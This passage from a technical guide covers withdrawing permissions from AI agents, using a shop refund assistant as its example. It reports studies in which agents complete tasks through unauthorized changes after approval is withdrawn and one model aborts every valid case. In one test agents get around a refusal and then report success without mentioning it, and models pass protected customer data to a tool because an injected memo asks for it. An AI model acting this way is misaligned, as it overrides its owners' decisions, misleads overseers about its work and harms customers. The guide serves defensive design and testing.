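Suppose the client renews its token and the new one lacks the refund scope. A server that checks the token before the grants returns `insufficient_scope`. Under the Model Context Protocol, a client acting for a user should then try to get a token with more scopes. The support worker, who wants to help the customer, sees a prompt to let the assistant issue refunds and clicks "allow".

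If the authorization server relies on the worker's consent, the new token covers refunds again. Unless the shop's server also checks the grants, the refund goes through and the worker has unknowingly overruled the manager. If the server does check them, the refund still fails, and the client may ask the worker again for a permission the worker can't give. As with the address change described earlier, the consent screen can also appear during unrelated work.

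Client software can restart authorization without any decision by the model. The MCP Ruby SDK used to report every 403 response as an error, but the change *Re-run OAuth flow on 403 insufficient_scope (step-up)* makes it restart authorization when the response is labeled `insufficient_scope`.

The server can avoid the problem by looking up the current grants before choosing a refusal. It should use `insufficient_scope` only when a new token would let the call succeed. The authorization server should also omit from the consent screen any permission the worker has no right to grant. The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients limit retries and track repeated requests for the same operation, but neither measure prevents the first misleading prompt.

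### Whether agents notice a withdrawal

A refusal arrives only after the agent has tried the call. Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents would stop before making the call, using five models and 18 tasks that each ended in a lasting change to a service. The agent's instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions it depended on still held. Partway through most runs, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions.

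Each task ran in eight scenarios. In two, nothing changed, and the agent either had a status tool or didn't. In the other six, the owner made one of two changes, and the agent received no signal, a factual notice with the result of its preparation step, or a status tool that it could query at any time. Each scenario ran on both an unprotected service and one that checked authority as it made the change, giving 16 conditions per task. There were 288 runs per model and 1,440 in total.

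The table shows how often agents completed the task through an unauthorized change on the unprotected service. Each figure is out of 36 runs unless the table lists another total.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool available | Runs that queried the tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
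| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |

Unauthorized completions fell from 80% of runs with no signal to 57% with a status tool and 18% with a notice, excluding Fable, whose totals differ. To benefit from a notice, an agent only has to see one message, but a status tool helps only if the agent checks it after permission is withdrawn. GPT did so in nearly every run and accounts for most of the improvement with the status tool. No other model did so in more than half of its runs.

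The results with no signal were partly unavoidable, because in 22 of the 36 runs the agent's ordinary tools couldn't reveal the change. In the other 14, reading the record again would have revealed it, but GPT still completed eight of them without authority, and Gemma completed 13.

Timing explains most of Qwen's 15 failures in runs with a notice. In 12 of them, Qwen sent the final change together with the preparation step, before any notice could arrive. Santos-Grueiro also compared pairs of runs that were identical until the permission changed, using only pairs where the notice came before the final step. With the notice, unauthorized completions fell from 14 to 3 in Qwen's 22 pairs, from 32 to 8 in Gemma's 32, and to zero for the other three models.

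Fable's figures warrant more caution because Anthropic's service refused 107 of its 288 runs under a cybersecurity category that also covers harmless security work. It refused every run of three tasks and none of six others, so the remaining runs aren't a representative sample. The withdrawals probably didn't cause the refusals, since the service refused 36% of runs without a withdrawal and 38% of runs with one. In the 36 runs planned for each signal condition, including those refused, Fable made 18 unauthorized completions with no signal, none with a notice and 17 with the status tool.

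The protected service allowed no unauthorized changes, as its design guarantees. Each model had 108 runs with a change on that service. In 66 of them, the agent had lost its permission for good and the right response was to stop. In the other 42, the agent could still finish legitimately, for example by waiting for a missing step. GPT finished legitimately in 30 of those 42 runs, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. All 13 of Fable's failures were due to the service provider's refusals.

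Rereading the current record seems a good response to a refusal caused by a changed fact. In the LangChain tests described earlier, the four models other than Qwen reread the record in all 20 runs where a protected service had refused them. They then made 19 authorized changes and no unauthorized ones.

#### Limits of notices

Some models keep working after they receive a notice to stop. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) sent agents a message to halt while they were checking a server's health. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both much older models, carried on in all 40 runs. They acknowledged all 20 messages placed in the conversation but none of the 20 placed in a command's output. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time on the same task. A program that ended the agent's loop when the message appeared stopped all 120 runs across six models. The agents in the service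 study had instructions that made the notice relevant, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

Other models can become too cautious. In a separate test by Santos-Grueiro, the model saw a flag if its information was out of date, and it had to commit or abort without checking further. GPT went ahead in only 4 of 215 flagged cases, but it also aborted all 54 cases in which nothing was wrong. Qwen went ahead in 207 of the flagged cases. A notice should therefore name the permission or fact that changed, and the agent should be able to check it.

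When the manager withdraws a grant, the shop's server could attach a notice to the next tool result for every open task that relies on it. The status tool is a useful addition. The server still needs to check the grant when the agent calls the refund tool, because the manager may withdraw it after the agent last received a tool result or checked the status.

### Using another route after a refusal

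An agent doesn't always have to stop when it loses a permission. In the code-publishing tests mentioned earlier, Santos-Grueiro had the five models use OpenHands, a coding-agent framework, to fix two old bugs in the software library Requests. The release instructions named a status command and told the agent to publish to staging, which had its own approval, if it lost approval for production. Each model did both tasks twice under each of four conditions, for 80 runs in all.

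| Condition | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval kept, protected service | 4 production | 4 production | 4 production |
| Silent withdrawal, protected service | 3 staging, 1 stopped | 4 staging | 4 staging |
| Visible withdrawal, protected service | 4 staging | 4 staging | 4 staging |
| Silent withdrawal, no approval check | 4 unauthorized production | 4 unauthorized production | 4 unauthorized production |

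After a silent withdrawal, none of these agents used the status command before first trying to publish. The refusal made them change course in 11 of 12 runs. Qwen and Gemma published in only 2 of their 32 runs and mostly hit the execution limit, even when nobody had withdrawn permission, so their results provide little evidence of how they handle refusals.

Publishing to staging respected the owner's intent because the owner had named it as the fallback and approved it separately. It also had a different effect from publishing to production, since code in staging doesn't reach production users.

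A separate grant is necessary but may not be enough. Suppose the assistant is also allowed to issue store credit. If the manager stopped refunds because the card system was faulty, $40 of credit might be a good solution for the customer with the broken kettle. If the manager suspected the customer of fraud, the credit would defeat the purpose of the withdrawal. The assistant probably can't tell which is true, and by default it shouldn't guess in order to finish the task. It should use store credit only if the manager has listed it as an alternative to refunds, and otherwise ask the worker to check. It should also tell the worker that it changed the plan. In one test by Lian and colleagues, agents got around a refusal and then reported success without mentioning it.

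### When the user changes the request

Users also withdraw permission when they change their minds. Cancelling every approval after each change is safe but makes users approve the same things again, while keeping every approval lets the agent act on old instructions. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) proposes recording which permissions depend on which, so that a change cancels only the permissions it affects.

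For example, a user asks an agent to book flights for two passengers, A and B, at up to $100 each, and then moves B's trip to Saturday. B's chosen flight and price depended on the old date, so they are no longer valid. A's booking is unaffected. If B's Saturday flight costs $120, the system asks the user to raise B's limit and doesn't ask about A again.

The graph has three kinds of node: permissions from the user, facts from trusted sources, and values derived from them. An arrow between two nodes means that the second depends on the first. Each node has a version number, and each derived node records the versions it used. If Δ is the set of nodes that an event changes directly, the affected set is

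I = Δ ∪ Reach⁺(Δ),

where Reach⁺(Δ) contains everything that depends on Δ, directly or through other nodes. The system recalculates the nodes in I and leaves the rest alone.

Six operations can change the graph. COMMIT records an instruction, REVISE replaces part of one, and REVOKE withdraws permission. GROUP covers a named set of actions, such as both bookings. CONFIRM approves an action and its consequences, and OBSERVE records a fact from a trusted source. Every operation except OBSERVE must come from an authenticated user response, so the agent can't approve its own plan.

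A derived value can inherit permission, be permitted only within a limit, or need separate approval. For example, a user who pays a $348 fare with a $500 non-refundable certificate must approve both the booking and the loss of the remaining $152.

Before each action, the system authorizes it, blocks it because it breaks a business rule, or asks for whatever is missing. To keep the questions short, it removes any missing item that it can derive from another. If M is the set of missing items, and m′ ≺ m means that m inherits its permission from m′, it asks only for

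F = {m ∈ M : there is no m′ ∈ M with m′ ≺ m}.

Wang and colleagues prove that F is the smallest set of requests that covers everything in M. The user may still have to answer more questions later, because an answer can reveal a new cost.

They tested the system with three models on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks. Across the six combinations of model and domain, the number of tasks with an unsafe change fell from 75 without a guard to 8 with the system. The system completed the highest share of tasks safely in five of the six combinations. In the sixth, DeepSeek-V4-Flash on retail tasks, it completed 85.1% safely, compared with 86.8% for the unguarded agent.

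A further test on the airline tasks separated the two main ideas. The totals below combine all three models:

| Permissions cancelled after a change | What the system asks for | Tasks with an unsafe change, out of 150 | Tasks completed safely, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Everything missing | 18 | 97 |
| All | Smallest set | 21 | 98 |
| Affected ones only | Everything missing | 16 | 98 |
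| Affected ones only | Smallest set | 6 | 108 |

Neither idea made much difference alone. Each task ran only once, with a simulated user, so a repeat could change these numbers somewhat.

The researchers also built ClosureBench, which has 936 test cases with repeated and simultaneous changes and uses no language model. When the user could answer at most four requests, the full system completed 91.7% of cases safely, compared with 69.4% for asking for everything missing and 37.5% for cancelling all permissions after each change. Reusing old approvals led to unsafe actions in 702 cases. The researchers designed the cases to include many linked permissions, so ordinary tasks may benefit less.

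The method depends on developers listing the dependencies correctly. If the shop forgot to link a refund's amount to the worker's latest request, changing "refund $40" to "refund $20" would leave the permission for $40 in place. The graph also can't stop a change between its final check and the payment, so the service that pays the refund still needs its own check.

### Queued, delegated and half-finished work

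When the manager withdraws the agent's permission to issue refunds, some refunds may already be waiting in a queue. The server should mark them as held, notify the people who requested them, and check the current grants again before releasing any. If the manager restores the permission a week later, the old refunds shouldn't all go out automatically, since workers may have paid some by hand.

Pressing "stop" or "reject" in an agent framework may not stop work already under way. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six frameworks, five of which can pause for approval before an action. In all five, an action running in parallel could take effect during the pause, so a later rejection could not prevent it. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with live models. On more ordinary tasks, models made their changes one at a time, so this could rarely happen. Khan also found that some tools finished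 after the user had cancelled the run or the framework had reported a timeout. In LangGraph, resuming a paused run could repeat an effect from before the pause.

Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program that every outside action must pass through. It holds actions during a pause, cancels rejected ones, blocks new ones after a cancellation and removes duplicate actions when a run resumes. It adds about a millisecond to each change. A builder who can't add such a program should at least compare the payment system's records with the list of cancelled tasks before telling anyone that those tasks sent no payments.

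If the assistant has passed the kettle refund to a helper, the server should check every grant in the chain, so that withdrawing the assistant's permission also stops the helper. The helper should tell the assistant that the permission was withdrawn. If it reports only that it failed, the assistant may start another helper and try again. The server should therefore record refused effects for the whole task rather than for each agent.

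Withdrawing permission doesn't reverse what the agent has already done. Suppose the assistant emailed the customer a return label at 12:00:40 and lost its refund permission 20 seconds later. The customer may post the kettle back and not get a refund. The assistant should give the worker a list of the steps it completed, the steps it didn't start and any whose outcome is unknown. For an unknown outcome, it should look up the original request instead of sending a new one.

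Someone then has to decide whether to finish the job or undo it, and either may need a permission the assistant no longer has. The manager could approve this one refund, or the worker could issue it by hand. For predictable cases, the shop can give the assistant a separate, narrow permission in advance, such as one to cancel a return label it created. The assistant should keep that permission when it loses the one for refunds, unless the manager removes both.

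## Testing that withdrawn permissions no longer work

After the shop's manager withdraws the refund permission, a refund call could still succeed, even if the assistant tells the worker that it can't issue refunds and the refund tool disappears from its list. To find out, the builder has to keep the old copies of the permission, make the call anyway, and check whether any money moved.

### A test plan for the shop

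The tests should run on a separate copy of the shop with the same caches and settings as the real one, using invented customers and the payment company's test mode. The basic test has six steps:

1. Create two similar orders, each with a grant for one $40 refund, and let the client collect its token, tool list and saved approval.
2. Refund the first order and confirm that the refund appears in the payment system.
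3. Withdraw the second order's grant in the permission records, as a manager would, and leave the client's copies alone.
4. Request the second refund using those old copies.
5. Look for the refund in the payment system, both immediately and after the longest delay that queues and retries could cause.
6. Restore the grant and request the second refund again, which should now succeed.

Without the last step, a mistyped order number could make a broken system pass.

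A script should make the test calls, because a cautious model might never attempt the refund, which would hide a missing check. Khan tested approval gates this way, without a language model. Each test changed one control. Khan decided beforehand what would count as a violation and recorded each effect at its commit point.

The builder can then change one thing at a time:

| Grant | Change from the successful refund | Correct result |
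|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn | None, so the token, tool list and saved approval are all old | No refund |
| Withdrawn | New token | No refund |
| Withdrawn | New tool list | No refund |
| Withdrawn | Saved approval cleared | No refund |
| Live | The refund tool now also accepts a bank account | No refund until someone approves the new version |
| Live | Another order | No refund |
| Live | Another ticket's task | No refund |
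| Live | Another support worker | No refund |

The test with only old copies is the most important, because only the withdrawn grant can stop the refund. If the client has a new token without the refund scope, the server may refuse because of the token, and the builder can't tell whether the grant check works. The other tests of a withdrawn grant help locate a fault. For example, if refunds stop only when the client gets a new token, the server is relying on the token.

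A test of saved approvals needs to repeat an earlier call exactly. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examined eight agent products and found that more precise matching of approvals to calls reduces the reuse of old consent but doesn't eliminate it.

An agent's memory can hold another stale copy, such as a note that "refunds under $50 are fine". Deleting the note may not be enough. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) describes tests in which a second agent could repeat a dangerous action after reading the first agent's journal, without retrieving the revoked policy. The shop should therefore run some tests with old notes and journals in place.

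Some calls must still succeed after the withdrawal. The assistant should be able to read and edit tickets, the worker should be able to issue a refund by hand, and a refund that a second manager has separately approved should go through. Surapani and colleagues note that studies almost always omit the rate of wrongly refused calls, even though a system that refuses everything would get a perfect security score. The shop should report that rate beside the number of forbidden refunds.

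### Finding the routes to test

Like the inventory, the list of routes should start from the action rather than the assistant's tools. In *Your Agent Has a Side Door* (2026), Ben Greenberg recommends including scripts and signed-in browser sessions, and noting whose identity each route presents to the outside service.

In the shop, the routes for sending money to a customer include the company's MCP server, any local server that forwards requests to it, queued refunds, the nightly job, helper agents, and the ticket status that triggers an automatic payout. Each route needs the basic test. If the payment system receives only the worker's identity on one of them, withdrawing the assistant's grant may have no effect there. The company then has to remove the assistant's access to the credential or make the payment system reject the payment request.

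### When the withdrawal arrives but nothing enforces it

Systems with several servers can report a successful withdrawal too early. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages:

1. The issuer records the withdrawal.
2. It queues a notice.
3. The receiving system acknowledges the notice.
4. That system verifies and stores it.
5. Every gateway enforces it.
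6. No forbidden effect occurs during the observation period.

The researchers tested this on 16 cloud machines. Eight gateways held a cached permission, and two receivers each forwarded withdrawals to four of them. The researchers cut the link between one receiver and its gateways but left everything else working. That receiver acknowledged and stored the withdrawal, but its gateways still allowed all 112 calls assigned to them. The test made 225 calls in total. Separate checks of the files and database rows confirmed that all 112 took effect.

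The result was the same in 30 rounds and in 30 more on newly created machines. No call took effect when the link worked or after the researchers restored it. The failure rate of about 50% comes from how they divided the calls between the receivers, so it doesn't indicate how often such faults happen in practice.

Liu and colleagues also compared three rules for declaring a withdrawal complete, using eight cases, only one of which was complete. Treating a stored notice as completion gave seven wrong answers. Waiting for every gateway's confirmation still gave five, because in some cases evidence was missing or a forbidden effect had already happened, which a late confirmation can't cancel. Their full rule, which also requires evidence from the outside systems, gave no wrong answers.

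The shop should copy this three-part design, testing while the update link works, while it is broken and after it is repaired. Before starting, it should decide which servers and calls to test and how long to observe them. A pass then applies only to those servers and calls during that period.

Testing with a live agent is also useful. When Liu and colleagues withdrew permission during an agent's task, working gateways refused all 31 of the agent's later calls across 20 runs. In another 20 runs with the broken link, all 344 later calls went through and caused 145 changes in total. The agent made no calls after the withdrawal in five of the 40 runs, so those runs should count as untested rather than as passes.

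### Measuring the revocation window

To measure the window, the builder can give the assistant a test grant for many one-cent refunds on separate orders, send one every 100 milliseconds, and withdraw the grant partway through. If t₀ is when the permission records save the withdrawal, and t₁ is when the payment system commits the last refund, the measured window is

W = t₁ − t₀,

or zero if no refund commits after t₀.

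The real window may be up to 100 milliseconds longer than the measured one because of the spacing between calls. If the two clocks can each be wrong by 50 milliseconds, that adds up to another 100 milliseconds. A window measured at 2.0 seconds could therefore be as long as 2.2 seconds.

The calls should continue well after the first refusal, because if the shop runs several copies of its server, one may refuse while another still uses an old cached answer. The builder should also use the payment system's commit time, since a call that starts before the withdrawal can commit after it.

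Each trial should withdraw the grant at a random moment. On a busy server with the 30-second cache described earlier, the window in which the withdrawn grant still works will vary evenly from 0 to 30 seconds, with a median of about 15. The longest window in 20 trials will average 30 × 20/21, or about 28.6 seconds. Reporting only the median would leave out windows up to twice as long, which matter most against an attacker who can choose the moment.

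In one set of Santos-Grueiro's reservation tests, the client typically took about 21 milliseconds to pass on a reservation, but the longest time between issuing a reservation and using it was 361 milliseconds.

A report should give the median and maximum delay, the number of trials, and the limit calculated from the cache and token lifetimes in the inventory. If the measured maximum exceeds that limit, the inventory is probably missing a copy of the permission. Rare faults need their own trials. For example, a hundred ordinary trials may not include a lost revocation event, so the builder has to block one deliberately.

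### What 300 successful trials show

Suppose the shop makes 300 independent attempts to use a withdrawn permission and none succeeds. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The failure rate could therefore still be almost 1%, or about one forbidden refund in every hundred attempts. A common shortcut for estimating this upper bound is to divide 3 by the number of trials, which here gives exactly 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

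The calculation applies only to the routes and conditions that the trials sampled. If all 300 trials went through the MCP server, they provide no evidence about the nightly refund job. If the shop divides them equally among six routes, each route gets 50 trials and an upper bound of about 5.8%.

Repeating the same test may not produce independent trials. If the shop runs each of ten setups 30 times and the setup determines the result, it has only ten independent results, and the bound is about 26%. Santos-Grueiro warns that neither scripted repeats nor model runs with different random seeds count as independent samples. Varying the orders, server copies, load and moment of withdrawal helps if the variations resemble real use.

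### What the decision log needs

A test can show that the server allowed a refund, but a reviewer also needs to know why. For a $40 refund at 12:00:55, before the manager withdrew the grant, the log could contain:

| Record | Example | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Times of the decision and payment | 12:00:55.1 and 12:00:55.3 | Whether a withdrawal came between them |
| User, agent and any helpers | Worker 7, support assistant | Who asked and who acted |
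| Task and original request | Ticket 42, "refund the broken kettle" | Whether the refund matches the request |
| Exact effect | $40 on order 1187, to the original card | What the server allowed |
| Grant, its version and who gave it | Grant 318, version 2, from the manager | Whether someone entitled to do so had allowed it |
| Policy version and matching rule | Version 14, refund rule | Which rules applied that day |
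| Facts used, with their source and age | Ticket version 7, read directly | Whether the server relied on a stale copy |
| Token identifier and tool-definition hash | Identifiers only, never the token itself | Which credential and tool version the call used |
| Amount reserved or already used | $40 reserved, $0 used | Whether other calls had used the limit |
| Decision and outcome | Allowed, with the payment reference | Whether the refund really happened |

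The log should store the values that the server used, because looking them up later would return the current ones. A reviewer can test the log by recalculating decisions from some old entries and the matching policy versions. If they have to ask the developer what happened, the log is missing something.

The agent should have no way to edit the log. Each new entry can include a hash of the previous one, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain of hashes. The company should also keep recent hashes on another system, since an attacker who controls the whole log could rebuild the chain. Logs also need access limits and redaction, because they can contain customer data from many systems.

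Surapani and colleagues cite an industry survey in which only 28% of organizations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor in all their systems.

### Why task success can't replace an authorization check

An agent can complete its task by doing something it no longer has permission to do. Santos-Grueiro demonstrated this with three tasks from τ-bench, a test of simulated customer service. The tasks were changing an address, returning an item and cancelling an order. Five models tried each task under several conditions, including one where the permission disappeared just before the first change to the database.

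| Condition | Runs with full credit from the official scorer, out of 15 | Runs with an unauthorized change |
|---|---|---|
| Permission kept, no protection | 11 | 0 |
| Permission withdrawn late, no protection | 13 | 13 |
| Permission withdrawn late, protected | 0 | 0 |

The official scorer gave full credit to all 13 unauthorized changes because it compares only the final database with the expected one. Santos-Grueiro had added the permission rules, so the scorer wasn't designed to detect these violations. But a company that relied on the scorer would prefer the unprotected system, since it counts every correct refusal as a failed task.

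Agents also make unauthorized changes when nobody has withdrawn a permission. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, each with a list of the changes the request authorized. In 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, the model also made an unauthorized change. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, where the test counted any change made before a clarifying question as a violation. On clear requests, the rate was 4.1%.

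Models with similar success rates can also differ widely in how often they make unauthorized changes. GPT-5.4 achieved the goal in 88.1% of runs and made unauthorized changes in 7.5%, while DeepSeek V3.2 achieved the goal in 87.6% and made unauthorized changes in 23.9%. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) found violations in about 27% of GPT-5's successes and 78% of Mistral's on airline tasks, although its broader definition of a violation also covers how well the agent served the user.

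The shop should therefore record two results for every test: whether the customer got the right outcome and whether the current grants allowed each change. A correct refusal should count as a success for authorization even if the kettle refund remains unfinished.

### Seven requirements from a 2026 survey

Surapani and colleagues derived seven requirements for authorizing agents from a review of 89 sources. The list is useful for checking a test plan, though they don't claim it is complete.

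| Requirement | A test in the shop |
|---|---|
| Trace each action to a verified chain of people and agents | Start with a refund and find the worker who requested it |
| Record delegation explicitly, with its limits | Find the grant that let the assistant issue the refund |
| Never widen authority when passing it on | Have a helper with a $40 limit try to refund $60 |
| Limit what permitted calls can reveal together | Combine data from tools that are safe separately |
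| End authority when time runs out or someone withdraws it | Withdraw the grant during a task |
| Enforce the rules outside the model at each call | Send a forbidden call from a script |
| Keep a tamper-resistant log that names the people responsible | Change an old entry and see whether a reviewer can tell |

Withdrawing permissions seems at least as urgent as identity, enforcement and logging for a shop whose only assistant could keep issuing refunds for 59 minutes after the manager forbade them. The survey, however, suggests that a company with one agent and a fixed set of tools can treat withdrawal as less urgent than the other three.

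The limit on combined calls is the requirement that current methods meet least well. Of the ten kinds of mechanism in the survey, eight did not help meet it, and two, tracking information flows and recording where data came from, helped only partially. None of the survey's three example systems met it.

### Harms that a per-call check can miss

#### Several permitted calls

Two purchasing agents that may each buy one item can buy two when the task needs only one, as Wei and Xiong (2026) point out in *Access Control for Agentic AI*. For money and other countable things, a shared limit like the one suggested earlier for ticket 42 prevents this. Before each call, the server checks that

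used + reserved + requested ≤ limit,

and reserves the requested amount in the same transaction. If one helper has reserved the full $40, another helper's $40 request would bring the total to $80, so the server refuses it. An unknown outcome affects the reserved amount too, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out, so the server should keep the $40 reserved until it knows that the first payment failed.

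Information is harder to count because an assistant might combine a calendar, location records and emails to infer a relationship that none of them reveals alone. Data labels can show which sources went into an answer, but not what a reader could learn from it. For now, the company should avoid giving one task access to sensitive combinations of data and have a person review the result before it leaves the company.

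#### Harmful details in a permitted call

An agent may have permission to use a tool but give it information that the agent was told to restrict. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek and Claude models to prepare a product offer using an invented customer profile. An untrusted memo claimed that the tool needed the customer's age, gender, income and occupation. The models included protected information in 40 of the 90 sessions whose instructions restricted these details. With the strictest wording, they still did so in 8 of 30 sessions.

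The researchers captured the calls locally, so no data was sent. Their remedy is a program that checks each field against its source, purpose and destination before the call runs. This works well for structured fields such as income. Free text is much harder to check, so a person may still need to read an email that might contain customer data.

#### Injected requests within the grant

A customer could write in a ticket, "Refund my kettle and send me last month's orders." If the assistant has permission to do both, neither call looks unauthorized. *The Ticket That Tells the Agent What to Do* (Stevens, 2026) recommends designing controls that assume such text has misled the model. In its design, each approval covers one employee, task, ticket and exact set of arguments. Replies without customer data can go out after an employee approves them, but replies with account data remain drafts for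 an employee to send.

Surapani and colleagues suggest requiring fresh authorization for any change that an agent proposes after reading untrusted text. The shop's assistant reads the customer's ticket before every refund, so a worker would have to confirm every refund. This rule is reasonable for payments but would produce too many prompts for ticket edits.

#### Facts missing from the policy

If the finance team is investigating a customer for fraud but the refund policy doesn't check for investigations, the server can apply the policy correctly and still issue the refund. A test whose expected results come from the same policy will pass because it has the same omission. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges this risk in tests where the service and the program checking it share a policy.

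The shop can reduce the risk by having finance and support staff write the expected results from real cases without looking at the policy file. After any bad refund, they should add the missing fact to the policy and the case to the tests. A daily cap on refunds limits the loss from omissions nobody has found yet.
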